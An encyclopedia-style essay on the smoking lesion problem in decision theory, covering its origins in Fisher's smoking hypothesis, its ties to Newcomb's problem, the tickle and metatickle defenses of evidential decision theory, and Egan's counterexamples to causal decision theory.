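# The Smoking Lesion Problem and Evidential Decision Theory

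## What the smoking lesion problem is and where it came from

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses between actions. In it, smoking is correlated with lung cancer but does not cause it. Some people are born with a lesion that makes them likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Philosophers use the case mainly as an objection to evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that a person should choose the act that would be the best news to learn they had performed. Learning that one has smoked is bad news in this world because smokers tend to have the lesion, so EDT seems to advise against smoking. Nearly everyone thinks this is bad advice, since abstaining does not remove the lesion. Many defenders of EDT agree, but deny that their theory implies it.

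An agent is deciding whether to smoke. She enjoys smoking and would rather smoke than abstain whether or not she is going to get cancer, but she cares far more about avoiding cancer than about smoking. She knows about the lesion and knows that smoking itself is harmless, but she cannot find out whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. Should she smoke? In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else, and the agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

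The problem assumes that smoking does not cause cancer. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, call it needlessly confusing because this contradicts what people know about tobacco.

### Two ways to score an act

Evidential and causal decision theorists both rank acts by expected utility. They list the possible outcomes, multiply the utility of each (a number for how much the agent wants it) by a probability, and add up the results. They disagree about which probability belongs in the sum. For an evidentialist, the score of an act *a* is

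Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

where P(outcome | *a*) is ordinary conditional probability: how likely the outcome is, given that the agent does *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a person should choose the act she expects to bring about the best results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Its score is

Σ P(outcome | do(*a*)) × U(outcome)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do* notation to represent an intervention, in which someone sets the act from outside and so cuts its links to its usual causes.

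The difference is easier to see in a causal graph with an arrow from the lesion to smoking, another from the lesion to cancer, and none from smoking to cancer. The lesion is a common cause of the other two, and smoking is a symptomatic act, one that is a sign of a bad condition but does nothing to produce it. Statisticians call this pattern confounding, as Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Sjölander's own diagram includes an arrow from smoking to cancer, which the standard problem leaves out, to allow for people whom smoking harms.

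Each variable in the causal graph has an equation. Whether a person smokes depends on the lesion and on other influences on smoking, and whether she gets cancer depends on the lesion and on other factors, such as luck. Intervening on smoking replaces the smoking equation with the chosen value. The equations for the lesion and cancer stay the same, so do(smoke) does not change the probability of cancer. Conditioning on smoking keeps all the equations and treats smoking as evidence of the lesion, which raises the probability of the lesion and therefore of cancer.

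### A worked example

Suppose 50 of 100 people have the lesion. Of those with it, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. Whether or not they smoke, 90% of people with the lesion get cancer, as do 10% of people without it. There are then 50 smokers, 40 with the lesion and 10 without, and 37 of them get cancer (36 plus 1). Of the 50 people who abstain, 10 have the lesion and 40 do not, and 13 get cancer (9 plus 4). So P(cancer | smoke) is 0.74 and P(cancer | abstain) is 0.26.

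Suppose smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100. For the evidentialist, smoking has an expected value of 10 − 74 = −64 and abstaining −26, so she abstains. The causalist uses the population-wide cancer probability of 0.5 for both acts. For her, smoking has an expected value of −40 and abstaining −50, so she smokes.

| | Payoff with cancer | Payoff without cancer | EDT score | CDT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
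| Smoke | −90 | +10 | −64 | −40 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 | −26 | −50 |

The exact figures matter little. With these payoffs, an evidentialist abstains whenever the probability of cancer given smoking exceeds the probability given abstaining by more than 0.10, and here the difference is 0.48. A causalist prefers smoking by 10 points whatever the overall rate of cancer.

The payoff columns also show the simplest argument for smoking. Smoking leaves the agent 10 points better off whether or not she is going to get cancer, so decision theorists say that smoking *dominates* abstaining.

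But dominance reasoning can fail. The lecture chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She would prefer not to have studied if she passes, and likewise if she fails, so she concludes that not studying dominates. Her mistake is to ignore that passing depends on studying. Dominance arguments require states that are independent of the acts, and causalists and evidentialists disagree about what "independent" means. A causalist requires only that the act have no influence on the state, and in the smoking lesion problem smoking has no influence on cancer. An evidentialist also requires the state to be equally probable under each act, but cancer is more probable given smoking. An evidentialist can therefore consistently reject the dominance argument for smoking.

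An evidentialist has a harder time dismissing the case where the agent can take a test for the lesion. If the test finds the lesion, smoking scores −80 and abstaining −90, even by the evidential formula. If it finds no lesion, the scores are 0 and −10. Smoking scores higher in both cases because the lesion screens off smoking from cancer, meaning that once the agent knows whether she has the lesion, her smoking is no further evidence about cancer. An evidentialist would therefore smoke after either result, yet she abstains without the test.

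David Lewis gave the complaint its best-known wording in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), where he accused evidentialists of an irrational policy of "managing the news", meaning that they act so as to receive good news about matters they cannot control. The abstainer in the example gives up 10 points for a more optimistic estimate of her health, but abstaining does not change her health.

### From Fisher's genotype to the lesion

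The smoking lesion problem began as a serious medical hypothesis. In the 1950s R. A. Fisher, a geneticist and founder of modern statistics who smoked a pipe, objected to the growing confidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. His proposal is usually dated to 1958, but Fisher (1957) had already suggested in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* that a common cause, "the individual genotype", might influence both smoking and cancer. He also raised the possibility that a pre-cancerous condition leads people to smoke.

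The evidence came a year later from twins. If genes affect smoking, identical twins, who share all their genes, should be more alike in their smoking than fraternal twins. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) reported data on German male twins. A New Scientist columnist objected that identical twins might simply copy each other, and Fisher (1958) replied in *Cancer and Smoking* with data on female twins, some of whom had grown up apart.

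| Twin pairs | Number of pairs | Pairs with different smoking habits |
|---|---|---|
| German men, one-egg | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| German men, two-egg | 31 | 16 (51%) |
| Women, one-egg | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| Women, two-egg | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| Women, one-egg, separated at or soon after birth | 27 | 4 (15%) |
| Women, one-egg, raised together | 26 | 5 (19%) |

(Two of the totals as printed are slips. The letters give 31 one-egg pairs for the men and, in a table, 33 for the women, but the breakdowns add up to 51 and 53.)

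The separated twins are a decent answer to the worry about copying, but all these figures concern only the arrow from genes to smoking. For the arrow from genes to cancer, Fisher could offer only analogies, such as strains of mice that differ in their cancers and a link between blood group A and stomach cancer. The twin data also didn't count against an arrow from smoking to cancer. The hypothesis failed as medicine because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, as *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts, and because a later study of identical twins who differed in smoking found more lung cancer among the smokers.

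Philosophers adopted the structure without the medical claim. Robert Nozick's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) describes a man, P, who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a dominant inherited disease and also carried a dominant gene for choosing an intellectual life; the other had neither. P is deciding between an academic career and professional baseball, and somewhat prefers the academic career. Choosing it would be a sign that he will die of the disease. Nozick thought it absurd for P to choose baseball for that reason, but he also noticed a problem with the example, which is that P's preference for academic life already looks like evidence of the gene before he chooses.

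Nozick presented the issue as a conflict between dominance and Richard Jeffrey's expected utility theory, which philosophers later named evidential decision theory. The *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*, written by one of the inventors of causal decision theory, describes how several philosophers then worked out causal theories in different notations. Some used counterfactual conditionals ("if I were to smoke, ...") and others used a list of possible causal backgrounds, but these turned out to be the same theory given some auxiliary assumptions. Jeffrey himself agreed with the causalists about the right answer in such cases.

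It is not entirely clear who first stated the smoking lesion problem. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), credit Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which the pair had circulated in January 1976. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Brian Skyrms's *Causal Necessity* (1980). Neither work matches the familiar problem exactly. Gibbard and Harper's best-known common-cause case concerns a king and a revolt. Skyrms describes a lesion, but it is in the wall of an artery and encourages eating cholesterol, which is probably why Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a craving for tobacco to an "arterial lesion". Eells's book, first published in 1982, then made the smoking gene a central test for EDT and defended the theory against it. The familiar version seems to combine cigarettes from Fisher, the choice from Nozick and the lesion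 from Skyrms.

### Other versions of the case

Gibbard and Harper's king is Solomon, who wants another man's wife. He has read that kings are either charismatic or not, and that their genes and early childhood determine which. Charismatic kings tend to act justly and seldom face a successful revolt. Uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and often lose their thrones, but their ignoble bearing causes the revolts, not their injustice. Solomon does not know which kind he is. Sending for the woman would be a sign that he lacks charisma, but it would not cause a revolt. The common cause here is a character trait that protects its owner, whereas the lesion is a physical defect that harms, and this makes it easier to imagine how the cause affects the choice. A king's character presumably affects his choice through what he wants and how he deliberates. A lesion might affect the choice to smoke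 in almost any way, and the usual statement of the problem does not specify one.

In the Calvinist version of the problem, the stakes are infinite. God has decided before a person's birth whether she will be saved, and nothing she does can change this. But the saved tend to live virtuously, so virtue is a sign of salvation. Should someone who would enjoy a life of sin give it up in order to have that sign? Intuitions are weaker here than in the smoking case, perhaps because people have other reasons to value virtue. The case is also somewhat realistic, since historians and sociologists have attributed this sort of reasoning to actual believers.

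Some retellings mainly aim to remove the distracting facts about tobacco. In the chewing-gum version in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum is therefore mildly protective in both groups, but chewers as a whole die far more often because most of them carry the gene. Unlike the smoker, the agent isn't trading pleasure against her health, since chewing improves her chance of survival even though it seems to be a sign that she will die. In the toxoplasmosis version, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and damages their health, and the agent wonders whether to pet a cat that she knows doesn't have the parasite. This has exactly the same structure as the smoking lesion, but readers don't have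 to set aside what they know about cigarettes.

### An experiment with cold water

People do sometimes act to get a favorable diagnosis. In *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984), George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had 38 students hold a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it and then pedal an exercise bicycle for a minute. They then told the students that there are two types of heart, one associated with a long life and the other with early heart disease. They told half the students that people with the good type can stand the cold for longer after exercise, and the other half that they can stand it for less time. All the students then repeated the cold-water test. On average, the first group held out longer than before, and the second group pulled out sooner.

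Keeping an arm in cold water can't give anyone a better heart, so the shift looks like news management in Lewis's sense. Only 9 of the 38 admitted afterwards that they had tried to change their time, and those 9 were less inclined to believe that they had the good type of heart. That makes sense, because a result someone produces on purpose is poor evidence about her heart. The experiment is good evidence that people are tempted to manage the news, but it doesn't show that doing so is rational. If anything, the denials suggest that the students would not have defended what they were doing.

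### Newcomb's problem

The smoking lesion nearly always appears alongside Newcomb's problem, the puzzle in Nozick's title. The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and Nozick heard of it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. By the evidential formula, taking only the opaque box scores $990,000 and taking both scores $11,000. A causalist replies that the $1,000,000 is either there or not, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. Philosophers have never settled the matter. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*,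 argues for taking both boxes in every version that someone could build with present technology, and for taking one only if the predictor works by simulating the agent's thoughts.

The smoking lesion problem resembles Newcomb's problem. In each, something the agent cannot affect determines whether she gets the large prize, and she then chooses whether to take a small sure gain. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent person must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain.

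One-boxers have a taunt for two-boxers: "Why ain'cha rich?" People who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. An abstainer could try something similar, since in the worked example abstainers get cancer at about a third of the rate of smokers. But the comparison does not carry over. Abstainers are healthier because fewer of them have the lesion, and adopting a policy of abstaining does not take anyone's lesion away. Sjölander proposes to measure a decision theory by imagining that someone enforces it on a whole population. Make all 100 people in the example abstain, and 50 of them still get cancer, for an average of −50. Make them all smoke and the average is −40. In Newcomb's problem, give everyone a rule of taking one box before the predictor examines them, and the predictor fills nearly all the boxes. (Some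 philosophers think the smoking case is ill-posed when everyone in it follows the same theory, because it is then unclear how the lesion could still make a difference to who smokes.)

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point by imagining two offers to a causalist. She would readily accept a chance to bind herself, before the prediction, to take one box, since doing so causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. If she were offered a way to bind herself not to smoke before any cancer develops, she would refuse it as useless.

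Two-boxers are largely unpersuaded by this, because the predictor has already made her prediction when the agent chooses. The philosopher James Joyce argues that one-boxers are rich only because the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning, and that a causalist could be paid too if predictably willing to leave the $1,000 behind.

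## The tickle defense and other replies for evidential decision theory

Defenders of EDT who think the agent should smoke say that the usual calculation leaves out how much she wants a cigarette, which she knows. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, her desire is evidence about the lesion, and she has that evidence before she decides. Philosophers call the felt urge a *tickle* and this reply the tickle defense.

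The defense requires that the lesion affect smoking only through the agent's desires or beliefs, and that she know what those desires and beliefs are. If both conditions hold, her choice gives her no new evidence about the lesion. The urge screens off smoking from the lesion, so an evidentialist can smoke.

Suppose the correlation in the worked example arises because 80% of people with the lesion feel an urge to smoke, compared with 20% of people without it, and people have generally acted on the urge. An agent who feels the urge should assign a probability of 0.8 to having the lesion and 0.74 to getting cancer, whether or not she smokes.

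| | Probability of cancer | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels the urge | 0.74 | −64 | −74 |
| Feels no urge | 0.26 | −16 | −26 |

Smoking scores 10 points higher than abstaining in both rows, which is also the causalist's margin. The evidentialist's original scores of −64 and −26 are still in the table, but −64 now belongs to smokers who have the urge and −26 to abstainers who don't. The original calculation compared these two groups, and nobody can move from one to the other by not smoking.

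*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out the general argument. Let T describe the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause and A the act. If C affects A only through T, then P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C). An agent who is certain of T can drop it from the equation, which leaves P(A | C) = P(A | not-C). Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A), and the act gives the agent no evidence about the cause.

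Neal finds this "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people approve of smoking because they can see that it doesn't cause cancer, and that the tickle defense is an attempt to remove causation from their reasoning afterwards. He may be right about the psychology. But the objection to EDT was that it gives bad advice, and if the defense's premises are true, it meets that objection.

### Does the agent know her own motives?

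Lewis and Skyrms objected that people may not know their own motives well enough for the tickle defense to work. Lewis granted that it works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise someone who cannot quite tell how strong her desires are, or whose choices depend partly on something besides beliefs and desires.

How much self-knowledge she needs depends on the stakes. In the worked example, she only has to bring the gap between the two cancer probabilities below 0.10, so a fairly rough sense of her own urges might be enough. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding gap has to fall below 0.001, which is hard to achieve through introspection.

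Eells replied that the agent doesn't need to feel anything in particular. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person perform the symptomatic act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If so, she only needs to know her own probabilities and desires. Philosophers call this knowledge a *metatickle*.

Jeffrey's version, which doesn't mention common causes, is that a person acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and by then she knows nearly everything she could learn from her act. For a while he endorsed a rule based on this idea, which was to choose a *ratifiable* act, one that still looks best on the supposition that you have finally decided on it. If the lesion works by influencing decisions, an agent who has decided to abstain would learn nothing more about it by smoking after all, and she would enjoy the cigarette. So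 abstaining isn't ratifiable, and smoking is.

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, recounts that Jeffrey had given up the rule by 1983 because of a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In the variant, anything that stopped one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other too, so each prisoner's act is still evidence about what the other does, even after he has decided. The equivalent for smoking would be a lesion that also makes people light up after they have decided not to, which is not very far-fetched.

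### What happens during deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey at first said little about how deliberation produces the self-knowledge their defense requires. Skyrms modeled the process, and the result was awkward for them. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains the model using Newcomb's problem. The agent assigns a probability to each of her possible acts and keeps raising the probability of whichever act currently has the higher evidential score. As she becomes surer of what she will do, her act gives her less evidence about the world.

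The smoking example works the same way. For an undecided agent, the two cancer probabilities initially differ by 0.48, so abstaining scores higher and she leans toward it. As she does, the gap narrows, and the two acts tie when it reaches 0.10. She stops there, because if she leaned any further, smoking would score higher and she would move back. She ends up fairly sure, but not certain, that she will abstain. Only an agent who starts out nearly certain that she will smoke becomes fully certain of it.

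Eells responded by giving the agent an urgency to decide, which pushes her out of indecision. Huttegger objects that EDT says nothing about how long a person is willing to dither, so this amounts to a new theory. He instead lets the gap shrink as the agent reflects on her attitudes, whether or not she is close to a decision. She may lean toward abstaining at first, but at the tie she keeps reflecting, the gap keeps shrinking, and she always comes to prefer smoking. Huttegger's model seems more faithful to Eells's idea than Skyrms's was, since it is hard to see why a rational person would stop reflecting while her act still carried information she hadn't used.

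The repair assumes that reflection eventually uncovers all of that information. Huttegger accepts that it may not, for instance if the agent believes a predictor knows more about how she chooses than she does. He says such an agent does not act with "integrity", because something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing her. Lewis was worried about more or less this kind of agent. Huttegger thinks one should compare decision theories at their best, and that CDT is also demanding, since its users need beliefs about every relevant causal relationship. That is a fair way to compare theories, but it doesn't much help a smoker who can't tell what her own motives are.

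Khan tried the repair on a problem where neither act dominates. Death reliably predicts which city a traveler will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a small cost. Under ordinary EDT, she should stay to avoid the cost, while some causalists who model deliberation tell her to randomize, fleeing slightly less than half the time. On one plausible account of how the gap closes, Huttegger's model gives no settled answer, and Khan thinks that agreement with the causalists would require further, questionable assumptions. But Khan also proves that these details make no difference when the payoffs have the structure of Newcomb's problem, so the repair still works in the smoking case.

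Sobel had given a simpler example of why dominance matters. A man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too fast to notice, when and only when there is some left, and that he is suggestible enough to go if it does. He should stay in his seat. But going would be a sign that there is popcorn, so EDT favors going, and the more he expects to go, the more he expects to find some. By the time he finishes deliberating, his act may well be independent of whether there is popcorn, as Eells argued, but only because deliberating has made him nearly certain that there is. The smoker can't make this mistake, since smoking is better for her whatever she comes to believe about the lesion. So the metatickle may let EDT give the right answer in the smoking lesion, but it doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in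 general.

### Could the lesion act on the decision rule?

The defense also assumes that the lesion affects choices only through desires and beliefs. But a choice also depends on a decision rule, the procedure that turns beliefs and desires into an act. Two people could want cigarettes equally and agree about cancer, yet choose differently because one of them follows causal decision theory. A lesion might be responsible for that difference in reasoning.

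Eells thought that a rational agent could ignore the possibility that the common cause affects her choice of decision rule, because whatever made her rational, such as her training and her genes, would overwhelm any such effect. Arif Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length defense of EDT, gives a reason that I think most readers will find more convincing. A realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who have never heard of it. These people don't regard smoking as evidence of anything, so EDT and CDT recommend the same choice to them. A preference for one rule over the other therefore couldn't explain why they smoke, and the lesion must influence them in some other way.

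In August 2026 Neal answered with a story in which nobody is ignorant. Everyone once believed, mistakenly, that smoking was correlated with cancer without causing it. Everyone also wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others abstained. Researchers then found that there really was a correlation, and a randomized trial showed that smoking was harmless. Interviews found no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and abstainers. The only explanation left is that the lesion inclines people toward a rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke.

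Everyone in this story has the urge, so the agent learns nothing from having it, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway, for the same causal reason as in the ordinary case. He admits the story is implausible, but not much more so than the usual one. Eells's argument requires everyone involved to have found the correct rule, and the history of Newcomb's problem suggests that careful people can get the rule wrong for decades.

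An evidentialist could reply that knowledge of one's own rule is a kind of tickle too. If the agent is certain that she follows EDT, she already has evidence that she lacks the lesion, since people with her rule tend not to have it, and smoking wouldn't weaken that evidence. So Neal's case is most troubling for someone who is still unsure which rule she follows, as many people who have thought about these problems probably are.

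### The cost in Newcomb's problem

If the metatickle defense works for smoking, it seems to work for Newcomb's problem as well. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires knows whatever the predictor could have learned from them, so taking one box gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT recommends taking both. This suited Eells and Jeffrey, who wanted EDT to agree with CDT, but it is a serious problem for evidentialists who think one-boxing is right.

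Ahmed is one of these, and tries to keep both verdicts. He accepts the tickle defense in medical cases, where the common cause plausibly works through desire. But he says that a person facing Newcomb's problem has no evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from everyone else who ever faces it. The predictor's record therefore still applies to her, whatever she notices about herself, and taking one box remains good news.

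Ahmed must therefore say that some apparent Newcomb problems are not genuine. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. Ahmed suggests that the participants thought the program had detected their initial inclinations. If so, they could observe those inclinations themselves, and EDT would have recommended taking both boxes. Neal agrees that EDT would recommend this if the participants thought so, but sees little reason to think they did.

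Ahmed similarly remarks that an agent who can feel the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case, one that could help decide between EDT and CDT. If he is right, the standard objection to EDT fails, but evidentialists can't claim credit for getting the case right.

The philosopher John Pollock challenged the Newcomb half of this position by supposing that the predictor relies on a gene, and that the agent can take a genetic test after the prediction. She would take both boxes whatever the result, so he argued that she should also take both without the test. (The argument about testing for the lesion has the same form.) Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem, because her act is evidence about the box's contents only before she takes the test. He says that anyone who insists this difference can't matter unless her causal knowledge has changed is assuming that EDT is false. The reply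 is consistent, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think that evidence without causation is a reason to act.

### Free acts and interventions

Huw Price defends EDT without relying on the agent noticing an urge. His example, which Dohrn quotes in *Egan and Agents*, concerns a chocolate lover who gets migraines. A pre-migraine state causes both the eating and the migraine, and the chocolate itself doesn't cause the migraine. Price denies that eating chocolate is bad news for her while she is deciding whether to eat it. She regards the choice as free and expects her deliberation to settle it, so she can't also treat it as a symptom of a state she is already in. A doctor watching her could treat it as a symptom, and so could she the next day. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who wrote that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event".

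The difficulty with Ramsey's principle is that people seem able to regard a choice as both their own and evidence of hidden factors. Huttegger sees nothing irrational, at least on the face of it, in believing that hidden factors influence one's choices and that somebody else knows about them. The principle rules out viewing any choice this way, which is more than a defender of EDT needs to handle the smoking case.

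A related proposal uses causal graphs. Meek and Glymour (1994) argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the debate is misplaced because one side conditions on the event of smoking and the other on an action that brings it about. An agent who regards her act as an intervention removes the arrow from the lesion to smoking in her causal graph, so she can use the evidentialist's formula and still smoke. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2016) extends the proposal to further problems.

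But an intervention can also provide evidence. Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, develops a point by Reuben Stern with an example on a smoking-type graph. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On one, she has a 0.9 probability of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 probability of getting cancer; on the other, both probabilities are 0.1. Smoking interventions and cancer are independent under each hypothesis. Yet if she intervenes to smoke, she should raise her credence in the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises her probability of cancer from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. She would then abstain because of a spurious correlation, which the proposal was meant to prevent. Stern's remedy is to evaluate each act under each causal hypothesis and weight the results by the agent's credences in the hypotheses before she acts.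 Schwarz points out that this is close to the earlier causal decision theory of Lewis and Skyrms.

### Cases that the tickle doesn't reach

Partly because of these replies, some critics of EDT now prefer other cases. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think Lewis was right about managing the news but that Newcomb's problem is a poor way to show it, because people disagree about the right answer and EDT is not the only theory that recommends taking one box. Functional decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs, also recommends it, but without managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein want a case where only EDT's recommendation is bad.

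XOR Blackmail, credited to Soares and Fallenstein (2015), is a possible counterexample to the tickle defense. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He explains that he sent it because either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. (XOR is short for "exclusive or".) Paying is now excellent evidence that she has no termites, so EDT recommends it. But paying doesn't remove termites, and someone who always pays receives the letter when her house is fine. Introspection doesn't help her, because the letter itself links her act to the termites. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay.

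Isaacs and Levinstein's own case has no predictor. Captors flip a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. Whenever it is red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he now sees a red light.

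If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture should be 0.9. If he does, this could be the second round and the light might be red only because he rigged it, so the red light is weaker evidence of tails. His probability of torture then falls to between 0.5 and 0.9, or about 0.87 if he gives the two rounds equal weight beforehand. An evidentialist who dreads torture would pay a dollar for even that small drop. But the coin has already landed, and paying only makes John's source of information less reliable. He also can't justify paying as protection against a bad decision later. An evidentialist can give that justification when she pays not to learn what is in Newcomb's opaque box, because the knowledge would lead her to take both boxes.

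Ahmed would not call this ostrich-like, since he reserves the charge for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, say with a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the label matters less than the bad advice. They acknowledge that their argument rests on a disputed assumption, that seeing a red light *now* gives John more evidence than the fact that he sees red at least once. Some philosophers who work on memory loss and self-location deny this. On their view, paying does not improve the news at all, and EDT would recommend keeping the dollar.

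## Egan's counterexamples to causal decision theory

The best-known problem cases for causal decision theory come from a small change to the smoking lesion. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005, final version 2007) keeps the common cause but changes its effect. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion harms people whether or not they smoke. In Egan's cases, the common cause determines whether the act will succeed, so choosing the act is a sign that it will backfire. Egan had given up EDT because of cases like the smoking lesion, and he had no third theory to offer.

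### Murder Lesion and Psychopath Button

In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. If she shoots and hits him, things will be very good for her. If she misses, they will be very bad, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life and resents them. If she doesn't shoot, life will go on tolerably. Mary has trained, her gun is accurate, and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks she would very probably hit him. But she knows of a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and a shaking hand at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have this lesion, so most of them miss.

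Mary must also think it unlikely that she will shoot. Otherwise she would already suspect that she has the lesion and couldn't be so confident of her aim.

In Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live alongside them than die. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

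The table shows how much each agent gains by acting instead of refraining. The Murder Lesion figures are James Joyce's. (Egan used +10 for a hit and −10 for a miss.)

| Case | Act | Gain if the common cause is present | Gain if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | +10 | +10 |
| Murder Lesion | Shoot | −30 | +10 |
| Psychopath Button | Press | −90 | +10 |

Unlike the smoker, who doesn't need to know whether she has the lesion, Mary and Paul need to know about their own conditions, so no dominance argument can settle what they should do.

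If *p* is Mary's probability of having the lesion, CDT gives shooting a score of −30*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 40*p*. Refraining scores 0. So CDT favors shooting exactly when *p* is below 1/4, and by the same reasoning it favors pressing when Paul's probability of being a psychopath is below 1/10. EDT uses the probability of the lesion given that Mary shoots, and recommends refraining if that probability is above 1/4.

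Egan thinks both agents should refrain. CDT is meant to capture the advice to do whatever you expect to bring about the best results, but its formula uses Mary's beliefs before she chooses, even though she knows that if she shoots, she will probably miss. Egan acknowledges that some people lack a clear intuition about Mary, but says nearly everyone agrees about Paul, and he needs only one counterexample. In *Egan and Agents*, Dohrn reports that he informally polled philosophers without training in decision theory, and they strongly agreed with Egan about Paul.

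Egan adds cases involving oracles. If a reliable oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you, you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning the neighbors' dogs would normally be a good way to avoid a bite, but here you already know it will fail.

The same method produces a counterexample from Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's Firebomb, the opaque box certainly contains the million dollars, along with a firebomb. If the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes, opening the transparent one burns the million.

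### Beliefs that change during deliberation

Suppose 80% of people in Mary's position who shoot have the lesion, compared with 10% of those who refrain. Her credence that she has the lesion then depends on how likely she thinks she is to shoot.

| Mary's probability of shooting | Her probability of having the lesion | CDT score for shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | +6 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | +3.2 |
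| about 0.21 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | −8 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −22 |

When Mary thinks she has a 0.10 probability of shooting, shooting looks good, so she leans toward it. If that raises the probability to 0.50, she thinks the lesion fairly likely and wants to refrain. But as she leans toward refraining, she thinks the lesion less likely, and shooting looks good again. Philosophers call this *decision instability*. The traveler whose choice Death can predict has the same problem, since whichever city he settles on begins to look like the wrong one. EDT avoids the instability because it scores shooting at −22 and refraining at 0, however likely Mary thinks she is to shoot.

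In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) argues that Egan has misread CDT, which requires people to use their current beliefs rather than their initial ones. Under CDT, Mary should shoot given her initial beliefs, but should refrain once she notices that she is about to shoot and infers that she probably has the lesion. Armendt thinks Egan's intuition comes from stopping the deliberation there. If Mary continues, she expects to refrain, infers that she probably lacks the lesion, and again has reason to shoot.

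Joyce gives a stricter reply in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012). He says that a rational agent must use all the freely available relevant evidence, so Mary must keep deliberating, which gives her more evidence, until she reaches the row where shooting scores 0. In this equilibrium the two acts tie, and she may pick either. Armendt doesn't require her to get that far, and says that if she is interrupted, she should do whatever her beliefs favor at that moment, which could be to shoot. But he agrees that at the tie she can "just pick".

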